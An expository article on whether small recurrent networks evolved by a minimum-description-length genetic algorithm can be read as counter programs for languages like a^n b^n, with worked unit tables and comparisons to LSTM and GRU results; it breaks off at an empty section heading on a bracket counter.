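# Whether small evolved recurrent networks can be read symbolically, and how counter and memory units arise in them

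## Recurrent networks, counting languages and what a symbolic reading is

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries numbers forward from each step to the next. Since about 1990, researchers have trained small recurrent networks on artificial languages, because they know the exact rule and can check what the network learned. They often use the language a^n b^n, in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that handles long strings correctly must keep track of how many a's it has read, and researchers want to find which part of the network does this. If some part counts up by one for each a, counts down by one for each b, and signals the end of the string at zero, then the network can be described as a short program with named variables and rules, which is called a symbolic reading. Researchers disagree about how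 often trained networks have such a reading, and about whether one that fits shows how the network works or only how someone has chosen to interpret it.

### How a unit keeps a value

A network consists of units, and each unit holds one number. At every step a unit takes its current inputs, the values from the previous step and a constant (the bias), adds them up with weights, and passes the sum through an activation function. For a unit with one input and a connection to itself:

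h(t) = f( w·x(t) + u·h(t−1) + b )

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t−1) is the unit's value one step earlier, w and u are the weights on those two numbers, b is the bias and f is the activation function. A layer of many units follows the same equation, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) uses this form for the Elman network, the simplest standard design. The numbers the network carries from one step to the next are its hidden state.

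A unit's memory depends on u, the weight of its self-loop (its connection to itself). If f leaves its argument unchanged and the bias is zero, then with u = 1/2 the stored value halves at each step, and less than a thousandth remains after ten steps. With u = 2 it grows about a thousandfold in the same time. Only u = 1 preserves the value, and the unit then also adds up its inputs. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber use a linear unit with a self-connection fixed at 1.0 at the centre of each memory cell of their long short-term memory network (LSTM). Additional units called gates control what enters and leaves the cell.

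Such a unit becomes a counter if it receives +2 for each a, nothing for a b, and a bias of −1. Each a then raises its value by 1 and each b lowers it by 1, so on aaabbb a unit that starts at 0 runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) found this unit in a network evolved by a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps the better ones, favouring those with short descriptions. The unit has no connection from the b input; when there is no a, the bias alone lowers the value.

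A counter unit rises by a fixed amount for some symbols and falls by a fixed amount for others. A memory unit is anything that holds a value for later use, whether or not that value is a count. In binary addition, for example, a network has to hold the carry, which is either 0 or 1.

The activation function can prevent a network from counting this way. Many networks use tanh, which maps every value into the interval between −1 and 1, so a growing count has to fit within a fixed range. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argued that an Elman network with tanh therefore cannot count without limit at finite precision, and that in practice it diverges soon after the count leaves the range seen in training. They concluded the same about the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular relative of the LSTM, but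 the LSTM's memory cell is not bounded in this way.

### Languages and the memory they need

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings, usually an infinite one. A recognizer takes a whole string and accepts or rejects it. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) criticize the fact that the theory is about recognizers while many experiments train networks on other tasks. They distinguish two common substitutes. In next-symbol prediction, the network must give the set of symbols that may follow at every position. In language modelling, it must give a probability for each possible next symbol.

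In a^n b^n, either a or b may follow aa, only b may follow aab, and the string must end after aabb. A language model also needs the probability of each option. Lan and colleagues drew n from a distribution under which, after an a, another a has probability 0.7 and the first b has probability 0.3.

Using next-symbol prediction as a substitute for recognition is less of a problem than it may seem. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) point out in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that a correct next-symbol predictor converts easily into a recognizer. The recognizer goes through the string and rejects it if any symbol was missing from the set predicted one position earlier.

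What a language demands of a network is a kind of memory, and the table lists the languages that matter here.

| Language | Rule | Example | Memory that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (01)^n | 01 repeated | 010101 | a finite-state machine |
| a^n b^n | n a's, then n b's | aaabbb | one counter, or a stack |
| a^n b^n c^n | n of each, in order | aabbcc | two counters; a stack is not enough |
| Dyck-1 | balanced brackets of one kind | (()()) | one counter, or a stack |
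| Dyck-2 | balanced brackets of two kinds | ([]()) | a stack; counters are not enough |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. No such machine recognizes a^n b^n. If a machine has k states, then two of the k + 1 strings a, aa, aaa and so on, up to k + 1 a's, must leave it in the same state. Call their lengths i and j. If i b's follow each string, the machine must accept both results or reject both, yet i a's followed by i b's is in the language and j a's followed by i b's is not. This argument holds for any k, but a machine with enough states can handle every string up to any fixed length, so success on short strings is no evidence of counting.

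A counter removes the limit. Weiss and colleagues define a counter as a device that one can raise or lower by fixed amounts or compare with zero. Their machine for a^n b^n pairs one counter with three states, because the count alone does not distinguish aabb from abab. The states record whether the machine is still reading a's, has moved on to b's, or has read an a after a b and must reject.

*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) uses two counters to recognize a^n b^n c^n. The first goes up for a's and down for b's, and the second goes up for b's and down for c's. A stack, where a machine can add or remove only the top item, fails because matching the a's against the b's removes the a's from the stack and leaves nothing to match against the c's.

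Counters fail on Dyck-2 because a recognizer has to remember the order in which brackets were opened. After ([ the next closing bracket must be square, and after [( it must be round, although the number of open brackets of each kind is the same in both. Twenty opening brackets of two kinds can come in 2^20 orders, about a million, and each order requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Two counters that move by at most 1 per symbol can reach no more than 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations of values in twenty steps. Adding counters lets the machine handle longer inputs, but as Merrill notes, the number of configurations of a counter machine grows only polynomially with input length, and Dyck-2 needs exponentially many.

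Trained networks show the same divide. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun et al., 2019), LSTMs scored between 99.98 and 100 percent on Dyck-1 but between 0 and 52 percent on Dyck-2.

### Discreteness in the network and in the observer

Programs give yes-or-no answers, but a network's output is often a graded score. An output is discrete if it comes from a fixed set of answers, such as a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Most trained language models end in a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since e to any power is positive, such a network can make a symbol very unlikely but can never give it a probability of exactly 0.

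Lan and colleagues used a different last step, which sets negative outputs to zero and divides the rest by their sum. A symbol can then get a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1. They also let the search use the unit step function, which returns 0 for inputs of 0 or less and 1 otherwise, and the floor function, which rounds down. If a network contains such parts, their discreteness is built in, and the reader doesn't have to choose the cut-offs.

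Often the observer does the rounding. Butoi and colleagues' networks output a probability that a string is in the language, and the experimenters count 1/2 or more as acceptance. Similarly, Lan and colleagues had to treat any probability below 0.005 as zero to score softmax networks on the Dyck languages. Rounding is harmless for scoring but contentious when researchers apply it to the hidden state, dividing a continuous space of values into regions and treating each region as a state of a finite-state machine. Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that the resulting machine depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries, and attributed the result to "the researcher's bias". Kolen made an exception for networks whose designers had replaced the continuous state with a step function, comparing them to digital circuits.

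Even an evolved network can need some rounding to be read symbolically. In Lan and colleagues' a^n b^n network, the output for the end of the string is always about 0.0000003. While b's are still due, the output for b is 1, so the end of the string gets a probability of about three in ten million, which a reader has to round to zero. After the last b, every other output is zero or negative, so the end-of-string output is the only positive one, and dividing it by itself gives a probability of exactly 1.

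### Three grades of evidence for a reading

A symbolic reading is behavioural if its only support is that the network's outputs match the program's on the tested strings. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on a^n b^n with n up to 100. It scored 100 percent on a thousand random test strings with n up to about 200, which alone would have suggested a perfect counter. It kept working up to n = 256, but then began to reject a^n b^n and accept strings with one b too many, because its gates never opened or closed completely and the counter went up by a slightly different amount than it came down.

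Scores can mislead even without such drift. A usual measure is deterministic accuracy, the share of correct predictions at the steps where only one next symbol is possible. In a^n b^n, those steps are the first a, every b after the first, and the end of the string. A network that does not count, and always predicts another b after a b, would miss only the end of each string. On Lan and colleagues' test strings, where n averaged a little over 500, it would score about 99.8 percent, which is what the best of their conventional networks scored. That score is therefore not evidence that the conventional network had a counter, though it may have had one.

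Causal support comes from an intervention in which the experimenter runs the network on two strings, copies the supposed variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the network continues as the program would. For example, if the count from a run that has read two a's is copied into a run that has read five, the network should then predict two b's. The share of trials in which the network behaves as predicted is the interchange intervention accuracy. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this test on a close relative of a^n b^n, in which a network must produce as many response symbols as there were demonstration symbols. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly tracked the count in a plot. Copying both units gave the predicted behaviour in only 39.9 percent of trials, with no regular pattern in the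 errors, so those two units did not hold the whole count.

The highest grade is a proof, meaning a derivation from the weights that covers all strings. For the evolved a^n b^n network, Lan and colleagues proved that it gives the right probability for every symbol of every string in the language, with an error below one in a million. The core of the proof is an argument about the counter that holds for any n. If the counter is k after k a's, the next a adds 2 − 1 and brings it to k + 1. Each b adds −1, so the counter is n − j after j of the n b's and reaches 0 at the last b.

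The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Nowak and colleagues give the standard example of how a counter fails without it. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so a counter that adds 1 at a time sticks at 16,777,216. A network that can hold only finitely many values is a finite-state machine, whatever its equations look like. This doesn't seem to be a special weakness of networks, though, because a counting program with a fixed-size variable has the same limit and people still read it as a counting program.

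### Three views

Lan and colleagues hold that networks evolved to be small can be read unit by unit, like a program. Kolen, along with Wiles, Blair and Bodén in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, sees recurrent networks as continuous dynamical systems that process languages like a^n b^n through the way their activity moves. On this view, a symbolic program may be only the observer's interpretation. Grant and colleagues think that the symbols exist and causally affect the network's behavior, but that they are found in directions of activity (weighted combinations of many units) rather than in single units.

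These studies used different kinds of networks. Lan and colleagues evolved networks that could include step functions and exact zeros. Grant and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights of a fixed design in small steps. Kolen's main demonstration used three tanh units with weights set in advance. A readable counter in an evolved network is therefore no evidence against a counter being spread across units in an LSTM.

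## How evolution and description length produce small networks

Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to produce the a^n b^n network. They scored each candidate network by adding its length in bits to the length of the training strings when encoded with the network's help, and the algorithm searched for the lowest total. The search was not designed to look for a counter. Both the scoring method and the genetic algorithm have precedents in earlier work.

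### Forerunners

In the late 1980s, researchers used genetic algorithms on neural networks, usually either to choose an architecture (which units exist and how they connect) or to set the weights of a fixed one. In 1993 Zhang and Mühlenbein, in *Evolving Optimal Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Occam's Razor*, did both at once. Their score penalized both a network's error and its size. On two benchmark problems, the method found minimal networks when the data were clean. When the data were noisy, the preference for small networks improved generalization and made the search converge faster. These networks were feed-forward, so they carried no information from one step to the next.

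Recurrent networks entered this research with GNARL, a program that Saunders, Angeline and Pollack built to evolve networks of any structure by randomly changing weights and connections. *Structural and Behavioral Evolution of Recurrent Networks* (1993) tested it on a search and collection task and reported that it could produce networks with "complex internal dynamics". The same researchers ran tests on a range of sequential tasks in 1994, and Lan and colleagues cite this later work as especially close to their own.

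The 2022 method combines free recurrent structure, as in GNARL, with a penalty on network size. Lan and colleagues called Zhang and Mühlenbein's measure of simplicity essentially the same as theirs, but Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, described its treatment of weights as similar to L2 regularization, a penalty on the square of each weight. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, whereas the 2022 method penalizes complicated ones, and this difference matters a good deal for counters.

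### The objective

Write G for the network and D for the training strings. The search tries to minimize

|G| + |D:G|

where |G| is the number of bits it takes to write down the network, and |D:G| is the number it takes to write down the strings with the network's help. One can picture a sender who has to transmit the strings to a receiver. The sender transmits the network first. Both sides then run it, and at each step they use its predictions to agree on a code in which likely symbols have short codewords. A symbol that had probability p costs −log2 p bits: nothing if the network was certain of it, one bit at probability 1/2, three bits at 1/8. A symbol with probability 0 would cost infinitely many bits, so a network that rules out something in the training strings has no chance of winning.

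Minimizing |G| alone would give a trivial network that predicts badly, and minimizing |D:G| alone would give a large one that has memorized the sample. Conventional training can also penalize complexity, but the experimenter then has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty against the error. Here both terms are in bits, so they are added with equal weight. The balance still depends on the amount of data, because the sender transmits the network only once, however many strings there are. A part that adds 60 bits to the network's description and saves 3 bits per string reduces the total only if there are more than 20 strings.

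### Writing a network in bits

The value of |G| depends on how the network is encoded. Lan and colleagues first encode the number of units, then each unit in order, with its activation function, the number of outgoing connections, the connections themselves, and any bias. Each connection is encoded as the number of its target unit, its weight, and one bit for its type. The bit is 0 for a forward connection, which delivers a value within the same step, and 1 for a recurrent connection, which delivers it at the next step.

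Some activation functions carry an extra charge:

| Activation function | Result | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| linear | the input, unchanged | 0 |
| square | the input times itself | 2 |
| ReLU | the input, or 0 if the input is negative | 4 |
| sigmoid | a value between 0 and 1, rising smoothly with the input | 4 |
| floor | the input, rounded down | 4 |
| unit step | 0 for inputs of 0 or less, otherwise 1 | 8 |

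Lan and colleagues set the description length of each activation function by hand to match an intuitive notion of simplicity. Their choices favour counters before the search begins. A counter has to add without squashing the result, and the linear function, which does this, adds nothing to the description length. The tanh function, which prevents exact counting, is not among the available functions. The scheme does not favour every program-like part, though, since the step function adds the most to the description length.

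Whole numbers need a code that shows where each number ends. This one writes as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101, and 2 is 10, so its code is 11010. A number with d binary digits therefore takes 2d + 1 bits. (The papers also give a formula for the count of leading 1s, log2 n rounded up, which would give the number 2 only one. The printed bit strings follow the number of digits.)

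A weight is a fraction with a sign, and its code consists of one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. The weight +2/5 becomes 1, 11010 and 1110101, which is 13 bits. The same rule gives these lengths:

| Weight | Fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
| 2 | 2/1 | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 |
| 0.999 | 999/1000 | 1 + 21 + 21 = 43 |
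| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 |

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compare 0.1 and 0.02234 to explain why the size of a weight is the wrong thing to penalize. The second number is smaller, so it receives a smaller penalty, but it contains far more information. They point out that a network could in principle store an entire corpus as a bit string in a single weight. Under the fraction code, encoding that weight would take at least as many bits as the corpus itself.

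In a counter, a self-loop weight of 1 preserves the count exactly and takes 7 bits to encode, the minimum for any nonzero weight. A weight of 0.999 takes 43 bits and loses a thousandth of the count at every step, yet a penalty on weight magnitude would slightly favor it because it is smaller.

### The search

Gradient descent cannot minimize this score, because |G| changes in jumps and so gives no slope to follow. It also doesn't change the network's architecture. Lan and colleagues instead used a plain genetic algorithm, and said they were interested in the objective, not the search method.

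The algorithm starts with random networks that have no hidden units, only inputs and outputs with random connections, weights and activation functions. Each output must have at least one connection from an input, since otherwise most of the starting networks would be useless. The algorithm then repeats one step:

1. Draw two networks at random from the population.
2. Compare their scores. The one with the lower |G| + |D:G| becomes the parent.
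3. Copy the parent and make one random change to the copy.
4. Score the copy and put it in the place of the network that lost.

The random change can add or remove a unit, a connection or a bias. It can also replace an activation function, flip the sign of a weight or bias, or alter its numerator or denominator. Because the weights are fractions, a mutation can set a counter's self-loop to exactly 1, whereas a method that adjusts real numbers by small amounts will usually end up near 1 but not on it.

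Mutation sometimes produces a cycle of forward connections, in which a unit would need its own output to compute that output. The program ignores the connection that closes the cycle and keeps the network in the population. The ignored connection still adds bits to the network's description, so selection eventually removes it unless later mutations build something useful from it.

A population of 500 networks completes one generation after 500 such steps. Lan and colleagues ran 250 populations, which they called islands, in parallel for 25,000 generations. Every 1,000 generations, or every 30 minutes if that came sooner, the islands exchanged two networks. Separate islands help because a single large population tends to fill up early with copies of one mediocre solution. Multiplying these settings gives about 3.1 billion scored networks per run, and each task had three runs. Abudy and colleagues,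 who later used a similar algorithm, ran each search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours.

### Why a counter pays for itself

None of these papers works out how much a counter is worth in bits, but one can calculate it from the probabilities of the task. In the training strings for a^n b^n, another a has probability 0.7 and so costs 0.51 bits, while the first b has probability 0.3 and costs 1.74. In aaabbb the opening a is free, since every string starts with one, and the rest of the decision about n costs 0.51 + 0.51 + 1.74, or about 2.8 bits. On average over all n it costs

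(−0.3 log2 0.3 − 0.7 log2 0.7) / 0.3 ≈ 2.94 bits.

No network can avoid these 2.94 bits, because n is random. How many more it needs after the first b depends on its memory. A network that uses only the current symbol can't predict when the b's will stop. Runs of b's are as long as runs of a's, so the best it can do is predict another b with probability 0.7 and the end with probability 0.3, which takes another 2.94 bits. A network that has counted the a's can predict each remaining b and the end of the string with certainty, so it needs no more bits.

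Counting therefore saves about 2.94 bits per string, or about 1,470 bits over 500 strings. The three numbers that define the counter take only 23 bits: 9 for the weight of 2 from the a input, 7 for the self-loop of 1 and 7 for the bias of −1. The labels for units and connections take more, but Abudy and colleagues, who reused the network, report a total of 139 bits for the whole network. Even if all 139 bits were attributed to the counter, counting would save more than that within 50 strings.

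Their figures also allow a check on a real sample of 500 training strings. With the network's help, the strings took about 1,532 bits, and describing the network brought the total to 1,671. Without memory, the same strings would take about 3,064 bits, twice as many. No saving on the network could make up the difference, because the whole network takes only about 139 bits.

In the 500 strings that Lan and colleagues used, n never went above 22, so the score did not measure whether a network was right about n = 1,000. The evolved counter still works for n = 1,000 because the counter with the shortest description has no upper limit. A network with a separate state for every value of n up to 22 could encode the training strings equally well, but it would need more parts to tell those states apart, and each part would add to its description length.

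The same calculation applies to the probabilities. A network can express the true odds of another a, 7 to 3, with a weight of 7/3, which takes 13 bits. Odds of 2 to 1 take only 9 bits but make the predictions worse by about 0.012 bits per string. That loss comes to 1.2 bits over 100 strings and 6.1 over 500, so the 4 bits saved should outweigh it on the small sample but not on the large one. The published scores fit this closely. The network evolved on 100 strings needed 0.294 bits per symbol on the test strings, compared with 0.293 for odds of 2 to 1, and the network evolved on 500 strings reached the optimum of 0.258.

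When two possible weights have the same description length, chance features of the training sample determine which one the search selects. Abudy and colleagues started a new search from the finished a^n b^n network. The resulting network also took 139 bits, but it encoded the training strings in 1,529.39 bits instead of 1,531.77. For 500 strings with 1,789 a's between them, odds of 5 to 2 give exactly the new total, and odds of 7 to 3 give exactly the old one. Both 5/2 and 7/3 take 13 bits to encode, so the search had apparently replaced the true odds of 7 to 3 with slightly wrong ones that fit the sample better. The b's still took no bits to encode, so the counting had not changed.

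### Results against conventional networks

Lan and colleagues compared the evolved networks with 84 conventional configurations. They took three designs (Elman, GRU and LSTM) in four sizes, from 2 to 128 hidden units, and trained each either without a penalty on the weights or with one of six penalties. They trained each configuration three times, producing 252 networks for each task and sample size. They then picked the conventional network that did best on the test set, which favored the conventional networks because the choice was based on test results.

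The table shows the results after training on 500 strings. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per symbol on the test strings, so lower is better, and the optimum is the value the true probabilities would give. Accuracy means deterministic accuracy, except for Dyck-1, which has no fully predictable steps. For Dyck-1, it is the share of steps at which the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the score of a hypothetical network that does not count and, once the b's have begun, always predicts the symbol it has just read.

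| Language | Optimal cross-entropy | Evolved | Best conventional | Evolved accuracy (%) | Best conventional accuracy (%) | Always repeating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.510 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.554 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.636 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| a^n b^2n | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.347 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
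| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.451 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.930 | 100.0 | 10.8 | – |

(For a^n b^m c^(n+m), the repeating starts with the c's, because the number of b's is a free choice.)

The conventional networks' almost perfect accuracy on the first five languages means little, as the last column shows. The a^n b^n test strings ran from n = 23 to n = 1,023 and had a little over 520 predictable steps each on average, so a network that misses only the end of every string still scores 99.8 percent. On the other four languages, the best conventional score is also within about a tenth of a point of what mere repeating would score. Lan, Chemla and Katzir warned about this flaw in the measure themselves a year later, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023), adding that even a small margin of tolerated error can hide such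 a failure completely.

It is harder to score well on cross-entropy without counting. A network that used as many bits for each b as for each a would need 0.516 bits per symbol on the a^n b^n test, twice the optimum. The best conventional network, an Elman network with two hidden units, needed 0.510. Other combinations of errors could produce that figure, but it is what one would expect from a network that did not count at these lengths. Weiss and colleagues argue that Elman networks cannot count without limit.

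Some of the 252 networks may still have learned to count. Choosing the winner by cross-entropy on very long strings favours cautious networks, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. An LSTM with a slightly inexact counter might be right up to n = 200 and then confidently wrong, so it could lose to a network that had learned only rough probabilities. The conventional networks also had little data. According to Lan, Chemla and Katzir's overview of earlier work, Gers and Schmidhuber trained an LSTM on 16,000 strings of a^n b^n, with n up to 30, and it still succeeded at n = 1,000. The 2022 comparison is therefore strong evidence about learning from a few hundred examples, but weaker evidence about what gradient training can do in general.

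The Dyck-1 row also needs caution, because accuracy makes the gap look too large. The conventional network scored 10.8 percent against the evolved network's 100, but its cross-entropy was only about 5 percent worse. At most steps, its softmax gave an illegal symbol a probability slightly above the permitted 0.005. Suzgun and colleagues reported LSTMs that did almost perfectly on Dyck-1, but they trained them on 10,000 strings and used a different criterion of success.

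The evolved networks also failed on some languages. After training on only 100 strings, they scored 100 percent on a^n b^n and a^n b^2n, but 96.5 percent on a^n b^n c^n, 69.9 percent on Dyck-1 and 68.6 percent on a^n b^n c^n d^n. Too little data may not be the whole explanation. The correct network for a^n b^n c^n takes 241 bits by Abudy and colleagues' count, and its two counters would shorten the encoding of 100 strings by about 590 bits, so it should have beaten a network without memory even on this small sample. The search probably didn't find it.

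Lan and colleagues also used test performance to choose among their three evolved networks for each task, although the method is supposed to make this unnecessary. When they chose by training score instead, the chosen network changed in several tasks, but accuracy dropped from 100 percent in only one of them, to 97.6 percent on a^n b^n c^n with the larger training set. For five of the six languages in the table, the networks were small enough for them to prove what happens on every string, so they did not have to rely on test strings. The exception is a^n b^n c^n d^n, where the best network they found scored 99.9 percent.

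## Reading the evolved networks unit by unit

Lan and colleagues prove what a network does on every string by listing the value of each unit at each kind of position in the string. The networks in these proofs have only one or two hidden units (units that are neither inputs nor outputs), so a reader can check the lists by hand. The lists also reveal some faults that don't show up in the test scores, and in two cases a reader can work out a test score from the lists without running the network.

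### One counter for a^n b^n

The a^n b^n network has an input and an output for each of three symbols: a, b and a marker that stands at both ends of the string. Its single hidden unit, unit 6, is the counter, and Lan and colleagues recognize it by its self-loop. At each step unit 6 adds up its own previous value, 2 if the current symbol is a, and a bias of −1. The outputs follow three rules:

- The output for a is −2/3 if the current symbol is b, and 7/3 otherwise.
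- The output for b is 1 if unit 6 is above 0, and 0 otherwise.
- The output for the end of the string is always σ(−15), about 3 × 10^-7, where σ is the sigmoid function.

With negative outputs set to zero and the rest scaled to add up to 1, the network goes through these values on aabb:

| Symbol read | Unit 6 | Output for a | Output for b | Output for end | P(a) | P(b) | P(end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
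| start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 3 × 10^-7 | ≈ 1 | 0 | ≈ 0 |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 3 × 10^-7 | ≈ 0.7 | ≈ 0.3 | ≈ 0 |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 3 × 10^-7 | ≈ 0.7 | ≈ 0.3 | ≈ 0 |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 3 × 10^-7 | 0 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 0 |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 3 × 10^-7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After an a, the outputs 7/3 and 1 add up to 10/3, so another a gets 7/10 and the first b gets 3/10, which are the true probabilities. The network predicts the end of the string without a separate signal for it, because only the constant 3 × 10^-7 is left when nothing else is possible.

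Unit 6 must use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0. At the start marker the unit receives only its bias of −1, so a linear unit would hold −1, but Lan and colleagues give its value as 0. Of the six functions available to the search, only ReLU turns −1 into 0 and leaves positive counts unchanged. A linear unit with an extra +1 from the start marker would also start at 0, but their description of the counter includes no such connection. If the counter started at −1 instead, it would reach 0 only after the first a, and the network would then rule out the string ab.

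Written as a program, the network looks like this:

```
count = 0
for each symbol read:
    if the symbol is a:       count = count + 1
    otherwise:                count = max(0, count - 1)
    if the symbol is not b:   a may follow, with weight 7/3
    if count > 0:             b may follow, with weight 1
    if neither may follow:    the string ends
```

The first of two steps in the proof for every n is an induction on the count. Each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1, so unit 6 reaches 0 only at the last b. The ReLU does not affect this, because the count never falls below 0 after the start marker in a legal string.

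The second step is to check the cases. The outputs depend only on the current symbol and on whether unit 6 is above 0. A string in the language therefore has only four kinds of position: the start, after an a, after a b with more b's to come, and after the last b. The string aabb contains all four, so the probabilities in its table hold for every string in the language.

The same four cases also cover illegal strings, because an illegal string matches some legal one up to its first wrong symbol. If that symbol is an a or a b, the network gives it a probability of exactly 0. If the string ends too early, as aab does, the network gives that ending a probability of about 3 × 10^-7. Lan and colleagues state a margin of error of 10^-6, which applies to each symbol separately. The errors add up over a string, so if the network generated strings, it would have about a 26 percent chance of stopping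 early in a run of a million b's. In practice such runs never come up, since each further a has a probability of only 0.7.

For a^n b^2n, the search found almost the same network. Its counter rises by 2 for each a and falls by 1 for each b, and the proof carries over.

### Two counters for a^n b^n c^n

The usual counter machine for a^n b^n c^n compares the a's with the b's and the b's with the c's. The evolved network makes a different pair of comparisons. Unit 8 starts at 1, falls by 1 for each a and rises by 1 for each b or c. Unit 9 starts at −1/3, falls by 1/3 for each a or b and rises by 2/3 for each c. (Lan and colleagues describe both counters in words with the signs reversed, but these are the values they list.) The outputs are again simple:

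- The output for a is 1 at the start, 7/3 after an a, and 0 otherwise.
- The output for b is 1 if unit 8 is 0 or less, and 0 otherwise.
- The output for c is always σ(−15).
- The output for the end is the value of unit 9, plus 1 if the current symbol is c.

| Symbol read | Unit 8 | Unit 9 | Output for a | Output for b | Output for end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | a |
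| a | 0 | −2/3 | 7/3 | 1 | −2/3 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | −1 | −1 | 7/3 | 1 | −1 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | 0 | −4/3 | 0 | 1 | −4/3 | b |
| b | 1 | −5/3 | 0 | 0 | −5/3 | c |
| c | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| c | 3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | end |

The tiny constant that marked the end of the string in the a^n b^n network is now the output for c. The network predicts c from when the b's run out until the output for the end rises above zero. For any n, the a's and b's lower unit 9 by a total of 2n/3, and the c's raise it by the same amount. The output for the end is at most 0 before the last c and 2/3 after it.

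Neither counter uses the b input. Unit 8 only distinguishes a's from other symbols, and unit 9 only distinguishes c's, so the search could leave the b input unconnected, which shortens the network's description. Lan and colleagues also point out that the network doesn't need a third counter for the b's, because unit 8 first counts the a's and then checks the b's against them.

Unit 9 compares the number of c's with half the total number of a's and b's. Lan and colleagues call it the counter for c's, and once the b's are over in a legal string, its value does give the number of c's still due. But it has the same value after aaab as after aabb, and on that value alone two c's could follow. Unit 8 prevents this, because it is at −1 after aaab and the network predicts another b. A researcher who examined unit 9 only on legal strings could easily give it too simple a name.

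### One counter for a sum

In a^n b^m c^(n+m), the number of c's is the sum of two other numbers, and Lan and colleagues remark that one would expect a counter for each. The evolved network has only one counter, unit 8. It starts at 1/2, falls by 1/2 for each symbol that is not a c, and rises by 1/2 for each c. The output for the end of the string is seven times its value. On abcc, where n and m are both 1, the network runs as follows:

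| Symbol read | Unit 8 | Output for a | Output for b | Output for c | Output for end | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 961 | 0 | 0.018 | 3.5 | a 0.996, end 0.004 |
| a | 0 | 121 | 49 | 0.018 | 0 | a 0.71, b 0.29 |
| b | −1/2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.018 | −3.5 | b 0.69, c 0.31 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | c 1 |
| c | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 3.5 | end 0.995, c 0.005 |

After the first b, the counter holds only the running total of a's and b's. The network doesn't store n separately and doesn't need to.

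The counter treats a's and b's alike, so it tracks quantity but not order. The network enforces order through the current symbol. The output for a is zero unless the current symbol is the start marker or an a, and the output for b is zero unless the current symbol is an a or a b. The network therefore rejects strings with the right totals in the wrong order, such as abbaaccccc, in which the second a gets a probability of exactly 0.

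The output for c is again a constant, σ(−4) or about 0.018, but here it covers three cases. It is negligible against outputs of 121 and 49, gives c a probability of 0.31 against an output of 0.04 (close to the true 0.3), and gives c a probability of 1 when every other output is zero. Using one constant for all three makes the network shorter but less exact. After the last c, when the string can only end, c still gets a probability of 0.005. At the start, the end symbol's output of 3.5 gives the empty string a probability of almost 0.004, though it should have none.

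These two errors contradict the theorem as published. Lan and colleagues state that the network's error is below 10^-4 wherever the right probability is 0 or 1, but their unit values give errors about fifty times that bound. Elsewhere, their margin of 0.2 is much looser than necessary, since the largest error is about 0.012. The mistake doesn't affect the network's accuracy, because the right symbol still has by far the highest probability at every predictable step.

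The unit values also explain why this network scored 0.268 bits per symbol, slightly better than the supposed optimum of 0.269. After an a, the network assigns a probability of 0.712 to another a, instead of 0.7. The test strings are all long, with n and m of at least 23, so another a nearly always follows and the overestimate improves the score. After a b, the network assigns only 0.690 to another b, but this worsens the score slightly less than the overestimate improves it. Calculated over the test strings, the score is 0.269 for the true probabilities and 0.268 for the network, the same as the published scores. This explanation is simpler than the one Lan and colleagues suggest, that the network may have picked up an accidental regularity that the training and test strings share.

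### A fault in the bracket counter

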